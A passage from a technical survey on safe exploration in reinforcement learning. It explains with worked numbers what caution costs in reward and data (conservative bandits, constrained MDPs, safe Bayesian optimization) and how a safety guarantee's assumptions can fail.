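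Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a given T, since a long enough run can make up for any single loss. The loss from a true trap grows with the length of the run. For example, the robot loses 600 if it falls with 1,000 deliveries ahead. The trusted region for 1,000 steps has a radius of 6.9, so it could contain such a loss only if L were about 87. For longer runs, L would have to grow almost in proportion to T, but the theorem assumes that L stays fixed. Liaw and Plaut leave such traps to future work. If a trap could lie among situations that look familiar, the robot needs a mentor or other evidence about the bridge before its first crossing.

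## What caution costs in reward and data

Many errors can be repaired. A company that tries a bad web page loses some sales and goes back to the old page. An agent that faces only losses of this kind doesn't have to prove that every action is safe before taking it, but it does have to keep its total losses acceptable.

### Saving up for each trial

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. In each round, the agent shows a visitor either the current page, which is the default, or one of K alternatives. If the default earns μ₀ on average and α is the permitted fraction of loss, the agent must satisfy

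μ(choice 1) + … + μ(choice t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t for every t,

where μ(choice) is the true average reward of the option chosen. The limit applies to the running total, so the agent can build up a surplus with the default and spend it on trials. Wu and colleagues call this surplus the budget.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on a standard rule called UCB, which always chooses the option with the highest upper confidence bound and therefore keeps trying anything that might still be the best. In each round it does the following:

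1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound on the average reward of each alternative.
2. It proposes the option with the highest upper bound.
3. It adds up the lower bounds of all its choices so far, including the proposed one, and subtracts (1 − α)·μ₀·t.
4. If the result is at least zero, it takes the proposed option. Otherwise it takes the default.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the default earns 0.5. Each default choice then adds 0.05 to the budget. The agent has no data on an untried option, so it assumes a reward of zero, which would take 0.45 out of the budget. The budget reaches 0.45 after nine default choices, so the first trial comes in round 10. The number of default choices needed is (1 − α)/α regardless of the default's reward, so a company that tolerates a loss of only 1% has to wait 99 rounds.

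The simplest alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to choose the default until the budget covers the largest total loss that UCB could plausibly cause, and then run UCB without further checks. With four options besides the default and a million rounds, this takes about 160,000 default choices, ignoring constants. With 10,000 rounds, it would take about 13,500, so the agent would never try the other options.

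The two algorithms differ in how the price of caution enters their regret. BudgetFirst multiplies the worst-case regret of UCB by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example. Conservative UCB only adds a term:

regret ≤ order of √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where n is the number of rounds and L grows with the logarithm of n. The added term stays small because UCB gives up on bad options. An option that falls short of the best by Δ gets at most about 4L/Δ² trials, so it can take only a limited amount out of the budget, and a limited number of default choices can replace that amount.

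Wu and colleagues also prove that some penalty of this kind is unavoidable. For any algorithm that stays within the limit on every problem with a given default, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order K/(αμ₀) and at least of order √(Kn). These bounds hold even if the limit applies only at the end of the run. Their algorithm is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

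The constants matter in practice, though. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the default earned 0.5 on average, the best alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4. With α = 0.1 and an error probability of one over the number of rounds, the detailed version of their theorem limits the regret to about 6,500 over 10,000 rounds, while an agent that always chose the default would have a regret of only 1,000. The theorem's limit falls below the regret of always choosing the default after roughly 75,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the limit is about 8,500, compared with 100,000 for always choosing the default. The simulations were more encouraging. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB, and having to learn the default's average reward made little difference.

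An older algorithm that met the limit only in the last round had lower regret in these simulations because it could explore early. The worst-case regret has the same order whether the limit applies in every round or only in the last, but an agent that must meet it in every round learns later. If an adversary chooses the rewards, Wu and colleagues' bound on the extra regret grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀), and they leave open whether this faster growth is necessary.

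### Most of the cost comes from pessimistic accounting

Conservative UCB values past choices at their lower confidence bounds. In the example above, with noise of standard deviation 1 and a run of 10,000 rounds, the lower bound for the best alternative stays at zero until the agent has tried it about 48 times. Until then, the algorithm counts each trial as earning nothing, so the agent must choose the default about 430 times to make room for those trials, even though the alternative earns more than the default.

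Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, measured how much regret this accounting adds. They simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true state of its budget. It had almost the same regret as UCB without any limit, while the ordinary version had much more. Most of the added regret therefore came from uncertainty about the remaining budget rather than from the limit itself.

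Their algorithm makes two changes. First, it adds up the rewards it has received and subtracts a single margin for luck, which is usually much smaller than the combined margins of separate lower bounds. Second, when UCB's proposal is too risky, it looks for the most promising option that meets the safety constraint instead of automatically falling back on the default, so more of its cautious rounds produce information. In the least favourable of 70 randomly generated problems, with ten options, a million rounds and α = 0.05, the first change alone cut regret by 43%, the second alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. The bound they could prove was no better than for earlier methods, which shows that worst-case theorems are a poor guide to how much reward is ordinarily lost to caution.

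*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) drops the margin by applying the limit to the reward the agent actually receives instead of its expected value. The agent tries an option only if its total reward would stay above the limit even if that option earned nothing. It still needs nine default choices before the first trial, but if that trial earns 1, it can make two more right away, even if both fail. The limit holds with certainty, and the extra regret doesn't grow with the length of the run. But the method requires the default's reward to be a known constant or to lie within a known range above zero.

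Checking the limit less often also helps. Garcelon and colleagues let the agent fall below the limit between checkpoints as long as it could still recover by choosing the default until the next one. With α = 0.1, a default worth 0.5 and a check every 100 rounds, the agent can start with ten untried options in a row. If all ten earn nothing, 90 default choices bring the total to 45, exactly the required 90% of what the default would have earned. An agent checked after every round could also make ten failed trials in 100 rounds, but it would have to spread them out and would learn later. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the penalty in Garcelon and colleagues' bound disappears. The agent has to be as cautious as before if checks can come at any time without warning.

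Some limits don't allow any saving. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the default's. Under this rule, an agent could never try an option it knew nothing about. The paper assumes rewards depend linearly on known features of each action, so trying one action gives information about others. *SHPRR* (2026) considers an agent that can't go back to the default and has to find the best option before its shortfall against the default uses up a fixed budget. With a budget of 5 and a default worth 0.5, ten failures in a row would use it up.

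Budgets are harder to manage when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that exploring may leave an agent in a very different state from the one its default policy would have reached, so returning to the default may no longer bring the same reward. The paper also explains that no agent can be guaranteed never to receive less than the default would have, because even the best policy can get low rewards by chance. Budgets also cannot make up for errors that are irreparable.

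### A limit on harm instead of a limit on losses

A conservative bandit has a limit only on what it loses while learning. Once it has found an option better than the default, the limit no longer matters. A constrained Markov decision process has a separate limit on expected harm, which still applies after learning ends. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes the first limit as a constraint on the learning algorithm and the second as a constraint on the optimal policy.

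The second kind of limit can therefore reduce reward permanently. Suppose a fast policy earns 10 per run with an expected harm of 2, a slow one earns 4 with no harm, and the limit on expected harm is 1. If these are the only two policies, the agent does best by using each for half of its runs, which earns an average of 7. Regret doesn't include the 3 lost per run, because researchers measure it against the best policy that respects the limit. The rest of this section covers only the additional reward lost and data used in finding that policy.

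Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate this cost for an agent with a simulator. The agent can ask for a sample of what follows any action in any state, and the sample complexity is the number of such requests. Rewards and harms lie between 0 and 1 per step. Vaswani and colleagues compare two standards for the final policy:

- *Relaxed feasibility.* The policy's reward is within ε of the best, and its expected harm exceeds the limit by at most ε.
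- *Strict feasibility.* The policy's reward is within ε of the best, and its expected harm doesn't exceed the limit at all.

With S states, A actions and a discount factor of γ, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³·ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵·ζ²·ε²),

where ζ is the slack, or how far below the limit the safest policy stays. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no limit on harm, so a constraint that the agent may violate slightly requires no extra data, as far as the order of the bound goes. The strict figure is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²·ζ²), which is 100/ζ² when γ is 0.9.

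### Where the slack enters

An agent that estimates harm from samples may underestimate it. To be sure of staying within the limit, it has to plan for a stricter limit, lower by an amount Δ that covers the estimation error. The slack determines how much reward the agent loses by doing this.

Take the best policy within the original limit and suppose that, at the start of each run, the agent switches to the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ. The safest policy does ζ less harm than the limit allows, so the mixture's expected harm is at least Δ below the limit. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the mixture loses at most

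(Δ/ζ) · 1/(1 − γ).

To keep this loss below ε, Δ can be at most ε·(1 − γ)·ζ. The agent therefore has to estimate harm to within about that amount, whereas relaxed feasibility only requires an accuracy of about ε. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so ten times the accuracy takes 100 times the data. Squaring the ratio of the two accuracies gives the factor of 1/((1 − γ)²·ζ²).

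For example, suppose the best policy earns a reward of 10 and does 1 unit of harm, the most permitted. The safest policy earns nothing, and the agent's estimates of harm may be off by 0.05. If the safest policy does no harm, the slack is 1, and the agent has to use the safest policy in 5% of runs, which lowers its average reward by 0.5. If the safest policy does 0.9 units of harm, the slack is only 0.1, and the agent has to use that policy in half of its runs, which lowers its average reward by 5.

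The table shows the resulting sample counts for 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out. Relaxed feasibility takes 10 million samples in each case.

| Slack ζ | Accuracy needed for harm | Samples for strict feasibility | Ratio to relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 million | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 billion | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 billion | 10,000 |

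The first row is a degenerate case. Total discounted harm can't exceed 10 when γ is 0.9, so a slack of 10 requires a limit of 10, which every policy meets. In general, the slack can't exceed the limit, so a strict limit always leaves little slack, even if some policy does no harm.

Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the factor on every problem. In the problems they construct, a small error in the estimated harm makes the best policy look forbidden, and the agent loses a lot of reward by avoiding it. The lower bound applies to these hardest cases, with a discount factor close to 1 and a small ε, and a typical problem may need much less data. The agent can estimate the slack to within a factor of 2 from comparatively few extra samples, so it doesn't need to know the slack beforehand.

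The known bounds on the number of samples grow further when there are several constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm to d constraints. Its bound is d times as large for relaxed feasibility and d³ times as large for strict feasibility, so five constraints multiply it by 5 and 125 respectively. These are upper bounds, and a better method might need fewer samples.

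### The same factor in other settings

The factor is simpler when slack is measured per step. With a discount factor of γ, a total slack of ζ is (1 − γ)·ζ per step, so strict feasibility multiplies the data needed by one over the square of the slack per step. Two newer results, for quite different settings, agree with this.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study agents that run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward per step. Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SA(B + H)/ε² samples, and strict feasibility takes on the order of SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²). B limits how long a policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, and H limits how much the starting state affects the total of rewards or harms. Because reward, harm and slack are already averages per step, the ratio of the second bound to the first is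 1/ζ². The upper bounds depend on an extra assumption about how much outcomes vary under each policy.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that has no simulator and learns from whole episodes of H steps. It needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. Strict feasibility therefore multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ζ², which is again one over the square of the slack per step. By this measure, learning from experience takes no more data than learning from a simulator.

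For a limit of one unit of harm per 1,000 steps, the slack per step is at most 0.001, and the factor is at least a million. A builder who wants a very low limit and certainty that the learned policy stays within it should expect to need a lot of data, or prior knowledge to use in its place.

All of these bounds concern the policy that the agent returns at the end. In a simulator, the agent may have sent thousands of virtual robots into the river to find it, which is harmless. Liu, Li and Yang's agent learns in the real environment, but their guarantee doesn't make each episode safe, because they add up how far each episode's expected harm is above or below the limit, and careful episodes can offset dangerous ones. An agent that exceeds the limit by 0.5 in half of its episodes and stays 0.5 below it in the others has a total violation of zero. Their agent returns a random choice among all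 the policies it has run, including the dangerous ones, and only the average harm over that choice meets the limit.

### Staying within the limit while learning

An agent that learns in the real world may need to respect the limit in every episode. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied this requirement in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. Over K episodes, earlier methods had regret of order √K but also allowed total violation of order √K. For a million episodes, that violation is about 1,000 units of excess harm, ignoring constants.

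Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a known safe policy and the expected harm c₀ of that policy. In each episode, it does the following:

1. It updates its estimates of the dynamics, the rewards and the harms.
2. It works out which policies stay within the limit even under pessimistic estimates of harm.
3. Among these, it runs the policy with the highest reward under optimistic estimates.

Optimism about reward makes the agent explore, and pessimism about harm keeps the exploration safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy that the agent runs exceeds the limit d in expectation. For long runs, the regret is at most of order

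H³·√(S³AK) / (d − c₀).

The margin d − c₀ serves as the slack, but it is measured from the policy the agent already knows, which may not be the safest one. Halving the margin doubles the bound on regret, so the agent needs four times as many episodes to guarantee the same average loss.

Early in learning, the estimates may be so uncertain that no policy can pass the test. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2022) handles this by first running the known safe policy for a fixed number of episodes. The agent then uses optimistic estimates of reward and assumes the most favourable dynamics consistent with its data. To compensate, it is pessimistic enough about harm to keep every episode within the limit. Liu, Li and Yang give the regret of this method as √(S²AH⁶K)/(d − c₀), which is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S.

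These bounds imply that, to reach an average loss of ε, OptPess-LP needs up to H·S² times as many episodes as the strict bound for the final policy, and DOPE up to H·S times as many, if the known policy is also the safest. With 25 states (S) and ten steps per episode (H), those factors are 6,250 and 250. Liu, Li and Yang attribute part of this gap to loose steps in the proofs, so it overstates how many extra episodes safety during learning requires.

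*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a method that makes the role of the margin easy to see. The agent runs its new policy with probability p and the known safe policy otherwise. If w is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's harm, the expected harm stays within the limit as long as

p ≤ (d − c₀) / (w − c₀).

Suppose the limit is 1 and the agent has no data on the new policy, whose harm could be as high as 10. If the known policy does no harm, the agent can try the new one 10% of the time. If the known policy does a harm of 0.9, that falls to 1.1%, so the agent learns about nine times more slowly at first. As data lower the largest possible harm, w, towards the limit, the probability of trying the new policy, p, rises to 1. As with ActSafe, the limit covers only expected harm, so the new policy could still do a harm of 10 whenever it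 runs.

### What happens without a known safe policy

The main restriction of these methods is that they need a known safe policy. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call having such a policy a standard assumption whenever the agent must never violate a safety constraint during learning. Their example is a self-driving car with a conservative rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits.

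Their own algorithms learn to balance several goals, such as speed and energy use, while keeping every policy they run within the limits with high probability. The limits can apply to the total harm in an episode or the expected harm at each step. Over T episodes, the gap to the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. One version explores before the goals are given weights, and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting without more data.

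Li and colleagues also show how the safety guarantee depends on what the agent knows beforehand. If it knows a safe policy but not how much harm that policy does, it can run the policy, estimate the harm cautiously and still have zero violation. If it knows only that some safe policy exists, it may exceed the limits while looking for one, but the total violation stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had obtained a similar result for a single goal, and the algorithm in *A Safe Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, by Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, doesn't need a known safe policy either.

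Whether bounded violation is good enough depends partly on how researchers count it. If safe episodes can offset dangerous ones, a small total may hide a lot of harm. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) counts only the excesses. Its algorithm plans with a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as data arrive, which keeps the total excess constant apart from logarithmic factors. But its regret over T episodes is of order T^(5/6) instead of √T. Halving its average loss therefore takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when regret is of order √T.

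### When caution is cheap

Caution costs little when the default is already good. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) cites a bound in which the extra regret is proportional to

Δ₀ / (κ·(κ + Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is how far the default falls short of the best policy and κ is the loss that the agent may make relative to the default. With κ = 0.05, this expression is 13.3 for a default that falls short by 0.1, 3.3 for one that falls short by 0.01, and 0.4 for one that falls short by 0.001. A better default lowers the cost because the agent gives up less each time it falls back on it. It also leaves less to gain from exploring, so a builder with an excellent default may not need a learning agent at all.

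The default can also be informative. In Wu and colleagues' model, the agent learns nothing about the alternatives by choosing the default, but in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), the default is a random choice that sometimes includes every option, so the agent keeps learning about all of them even when it acts cautiously.

A builder who can't collect enough data for strict feasibility can give up some reward instead. Suppose the true limit is 1, the slack is 1 and γ is 0.9. The builder can set the agent's limit to 0.9 and require only relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1. The final policy may then exceed 0.9 by up to 0.1, which keeps it within the true limit. This takes about a hundredth of the data that strict feasibility would take at the same ε, but the policy's reward may fall short of the best by up to 1.1 instead of 0.1, out of a possible total of 10. The trade is good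 when data are hard to collect and the best policy isn't much better than a slightly more cautious one.

A constraint can reduce the data an agent needs by ruling out actions it would otherwise have to learn about. The sample complexity bounds above for strict and relaxed feasibility are proportional to the number of actions, apart from logarithms, so a reliable list of prohibitions that removes half of the actions in every state also roughly halves those bounds. This is one likely reason why Galesloot and colleagues' shield helped most when data were scarce. Some of this saving disappears if the agent has to find out for itself which actions are forbidden. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies such an agent, which may exceed the limits while it explores. Its regret is low when the results of safe policies vary little and unsafe actions are easy to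 identify, and highest when an action is only slightly over the limit.

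## Checking the assumptions behind a guarantee

A builder gives up reward and collects extra data to make an agent safer, but that safety depends on assumptions about the sensors, the model and the environment. If one of these is false, the agent will still calculate an error rate of 0.1%, even if the true rate is higher. Its calculations won't show the discrepancy, so the builder has to look for signs of it elsewhere.

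### Readings that copy each other

The tapping robot crosses a bridge once clear rings outnumber dull thuds by five. If the taps are independent, it crosses a rotten bridge only about 0.1% of the time. Suppose a software fault records every measurement five times. A tap on a rotten bridge wrongly rings clear 20% of the time, and the robot now counts that ring as five and crosses immediately. It therefore crosses 20% of rotten bridges instead of 0.1%. It also turns back from 20% of sound bridges, because it counts one dull thud as five.

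The five copies multiply the robot's likelihood ratio by 4⁵ = 1,024, although they contain the evidence of a single reading, which should multiply it by only 4. A stricter threshold is a poor remedy. If the robot waits for a net lead of ten, it calculates a false permission rate below one in a million, but the true rate is 4.8%. Partial copying also makes the original rule much less safe. If each reading has a 50% chance of repeating the one before it, a robot following that rule crosses 5.7% of rotten bridges.

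When readings are repeated, neighbouring ones agree too often. Independent taps on the same bridge agree 68% of the time, whether the bridge is sound or rotten. That rises to 84% with the 50% chance of repetition and to 94% with blocks of five copies. A builder can therefore detect the repetition without knowing the condition of any bridge.

The remedy is to count each block once, or to use only readings that are far enough apart. Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, had to space out their readings of a pendulum because its position at one moment largely determines its position at the next. They recorded two separate runs under the same conditions and compared them at wider and wider spacings. Once the readings were more than 50 steps apart, the runs reliably looked alike, so they kept every 50th reading, which reduces 2,500 readings to 50.

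Spacing out the readings doesn't help with an error they all share. If a wet deck makes rotten planks ring clear, they will still ring clear an hour later, so the robot needs a different kind of test.

### A guessed limit on irregularity

The guarantees for safe-set algorithms that use Gaussian processes depend on B, the limit on the true function's roughness. The measure of roughness is the function's norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel leads one to expect. The confidence interval at each option is

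mean ± (B + a term for noise) × standard deviation.

If the true norm is 10 and the builder guesses 2.5, every interval is too narrow by 7.5 standard deviations on each side.

Many implementations don't use B and instead fix the whole multiplier at 2, 3 or 4. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports that most algorithms of this type still use a fixed value. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and three colleagues tested how this affects the intervals by generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drawing 10,000 noisy datasets from each. With a multiplier of 2, the function left its confidence band at one or more points in 27% of cases on average.

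They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 tests per run and a permitted failure probability of 1%. Final performance in the table is the value of the agent's chosen option, scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

| Setting | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
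|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz rule only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is just under the permitted 1%. This could easily mislead a builder, because the theorem guarantees at most 1% for every function that satisfies its assumptions, and the builder's one function may be the worst. Guessing high is safe, but when B is twice the true value, two thirds of runs never get started. It is also unclear which values are high. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that B cannot currently be derived from ordinary engineering knowledge.

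Fiedler and colleagues therefore removed B from the safety rule. Their algorithm, LoSBO, still uses the Lipschitz constant L, but it starts from the reading minus the largest possible measurement error, E, instead of the Gaussian process's lower bound, as the robot did when it went from 2 to 3.6 km/h. The Gaussian process only chooses which certified option to test next, so a bad model can waste tests but can't make them dangerous. If E and L are correct, every test is certain to be safe. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could.

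LoSBO's zero violations follow from its theorem, because the experiments set L 10% above the value computed from the true function. A builder can't compute L from an unknown function, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on L isn't easy to determine in practice either. If the robot's margin can change by 1 cm per km/h instead of 0.5, its first measurement justifies speeds up to 2.8 km/h, not 3.6. The advantage of L is that engineers understand what it means and data can refute it. If L is 0.5 and the measurement error is at most 0.2 cm, two margins measured 1 km/h apart should never differ by more than 0.9 cm, so a larger difference would show that L is too low. Data can't confirm L, because the function may be steepest at speeds the robot hasn't tried.

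In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) keep B, the bound on the unknown function's norm, but estimate it from data. In each round, their program generates many random functions that fit the readings so far, calculates their norms and uses one of the largest as B. With 64 random functions, their theorem gives 99% confidence that B has at least a 90% probability of being high enough. They used the method to tune controllers in simulators and on a real pendulum.

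The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The builder no longer has to guess B, but has to believe that the real system is typical of what the program generates. Someone also has to choose the range from which the program draws its random coefficients, and a wider range gives larger norms. A bridge with a sharp resonance at one speed could easily be more irregular than anything in the sample.

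### A change the agent cannot see

A guarantee for one environment doesn't carry over to another. If frost halves the strength of the planks, last month's safe crossings are evidence about a different bridge. Baumann and Schön study the case where the environment switches between several conditions, or contexts, that the agent can't observe directly. Their test system is a pole that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. Before each trial, someone may attach one of two weights to the pole, and the agent sees only a photograph. It proceeds as follows:

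1. A classifier estimates the probability of each context from the photograph, with a bound on its own error.
2. If the lower bound for one context exceeds a threshold, the agent uses what it has learned for that context.
3. Otherwise, it runs a controller known to be safe in every context, adds a test signal and records how the pole moves.
4. It compares this recording with earlier ones. If one is similar enough, the agent adopts its context, and if none is, it registers a new one.

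Each identified context also gives the classifier another labelled photograph, so the agent needs fewer test runs over time.

The pole never fell in the real experiments, and the agent identified the context correctly every time it ran the test. In a simulation of 1,000 trials, SafeOpt dropped the pole 55 times when it ignored the context and never when it identified the context. Running the test before every trial doubled the total time, and the classifier saved some of that added time.

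The theorem is much weaker than these results. It guarantees that a single trial is safe with a probability of at least the classifier's threshold multiplied by three other terms. With the threshold of 0.8 that Baumann and Schön used in the simulation, and 99% for each of the other terms, the guaranteed probability is only 78%. The proof also needs a known limit on the norm of the classifier's target functions, which is the same problem as with B. Distinguishing the unweighted pole from the pole with the first weight at the stated confidence would have taken about 350,000 readings, although 2,500 were enough in the experiments.

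The method can recognise a change only if it affects the recorded movement. If frost weakened the planks without changing how they sway, the method would still infer the old context until a plank broke.

### Situations unlike anything in training

A builder can't prepare a test for every change. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) examined whether an agent can work out the cautious action for itself in a new situation. Their agent trains in familiar situations and then has to act in unfamiliar ones without feedback.

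In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit, earning 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh represents asking for help and always earns 0.25, but nobody tells the agent that this action is special. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. A single neural network trained to predict rewards asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures, because it nearly always predicted a reward above 0.25 for at least one digit.

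The cautious agent trains a large ensemble of such networks. Their predictions agree for digits, where all the networks were trained on the correct answers, and tend to differ for shoes. To choose a policy, the agent repeatedly draws 20 networks at random, takes the prediction that is worst for its current policy, and shifts towards actions that do better under that prediction. When it planned for one picture at a time, it asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. The letters it still treated as digits were those that look like digits, such as "o" (0), "s" (5) and "z" (2). It asked for help with less than 2% of familiar digits.

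The agent was much less cautious when it planned one policy for a whole collection of pictures, asking for help with 29% of the clothing and at most 6% of the letters. The worst network is then the one that is worst on average over the collection, so it is less pessimistic about any particular picture.

In a harder version, asking for help earned a small reward if a signal showed that help was available and the largest penalty if it wasn't. When help was unavailable, the cautious agents never asked for it and shifted towards answers with smaller penalties for being wrong. In a driving task, obstacles stood only beside the road during training but later appeared on it. Ordinary agents nearly always kept driving at full speed, while cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles.

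An agent with little data isn't automatically careful, because it has to know its safe default well before uncertainty will lead it to choose that default. When the networks trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, planning for the worst case produced no extra caution. The networks hadn't yet learned that asking for help reliably gives a reward of 0.25, so they were as uncertain about asking as about everything else. With 10% of the data, the extra caution returned.

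The method covers only uncertainty about rewards. It assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead, so it doesn't help when a robot can't predict whether a plank will hold. It also depends on disagreement between the networks, but they can all be wrong in the same way. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn that filters built on learned models can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe.

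### Caution that blocks its own correction

An agent that wrongly believes an action is dangerous never takes it, so it never collects the data that would correct the belief. If it wrongly believes the action is safe, it will eventually take it and discover the mistake.

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an agent that crosses a slippery bridge on a grid of 400 cells. A move goes as intended 96% of the time, and otherwise the agent slips in a random direction. For each action in each cell, the agent keeps a count of every possible outcome, starting from prior counts that the builder chooses. From these it estimates the average risk of entering an unsafe cell within two steps, and the variance of that estimate. It allows an action only if

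average risk + √( variance × C/(1 − C) )

is below a limit, where C is the required confidence. At C = 0.9, the safety allowance is three standard deviations, and C falls as the agent revisits a cell. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest average risk.

The table gives averages over ten runs, each with five available actions (four directions and "stay"). Q-learning is a standard algorithm, used here with a penalty for unsafe cells.

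| Prior belief that a move goes as intended | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Entries into unsafe cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no information) | 33% | 500 | 404 | 54 |
| 20% (no information) | 1% | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| 75% (pessimistic) | 1% | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| 96% (correct) | 1% | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| 96% (correct) | 0.33% | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning | none | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

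The stricter limit led to more accidents for the agent with no prior information, which failed in 28% of episodes compared with 11%. When this agent first came near an unsafe cell, it rated every action as too risky and picked one at random. In one run it picked "stay" and remained where it was. That made "stay" look like the safest action, so the agent chose it on every later visit, despite a risk of about 1% at each step, until it slipped.

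Mitta and colleagues also point out that, whatever the prior, a strict limit can keep the agent from ever trying actions that may be optimal. Under the pessimistic prior, each wrong direction starts with a probability of 6.25%. Even if an action always goes as intended, the agent has to observe it 84 times in the same cell before that probability falls to 1%, and it can't observe an action that the limit forbids. With diagonal moves added, the agent with this prior and a 1% limit crossed only about 18 times in 500 episodes. Raising the limit to 33% increased crossings to 445, but accidents rose from about 15 to 39.

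Pessimism did help in the version with five actions. The agent with the correct prior had more accidents because it regularly stood next to unsafe cells, having correctly estimated the risk at about 1% and accepted it. The pessimistic agent stayed one cell further away. A builder who wants that distance can get it more reliably with an accurate prior and a lower limit, as the 0.33% row shows. Pooling data across cells would also help.

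Neural networks can have the same problem. A safety critic is a network that predicts how much harm will follow an action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains one to overestimate the probability of failure, so that the agent avoids actions it knows little about. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, object that this can make everything look about equally dangerous, which leaves the policy with no signal about which direction leads away from harm. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes a related problem, in which heavy penalties for early violations keep an agent from ever trying risky but rewarding behaviour.

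Bethell and colleagues' critic adds pessimism mainly where its predictions are uncertain, and doubles it where the predicted harm is above average. It also moves its least certain predictions towards those for similar, better-known cases. On a task with a simulated car, the slopes of its predicted harm had an error of 0.10, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative critic.

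The improvement in behaviour is smaller. In a task where the car has to press buttons among hazards, average harm was 9.5 for an agent with no safety constraint, 6.0 with the new critic and 5.6 with the conservative critic. Reward was 6.4 with the new critic and 5.5 with the conservative one. Harm varied by more than 2 in either direction for both critics, so the new critic's main advantage over the conservative one was higher reward at a similar level of harm. In a harder version of the task, the new critic did slightly better on both harm and reward.

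### Checks to run in use

A builder can watch for all of these failures while the agent is working. The most direct check is calibration, which means keeping some recorded transitions out of the model's training data and counting how many fall outside its 95% prediction intervals. If the intervals are right, about 10 out of 200 independent transitions should fall outside them, and 18 or more will fall outside less than 2% of the time. The builder should hold back whole runs, because a transition from the middle of a run closely resembles its neighbours in the training data. A daily check needs a statistical test that allows for repeated checking.

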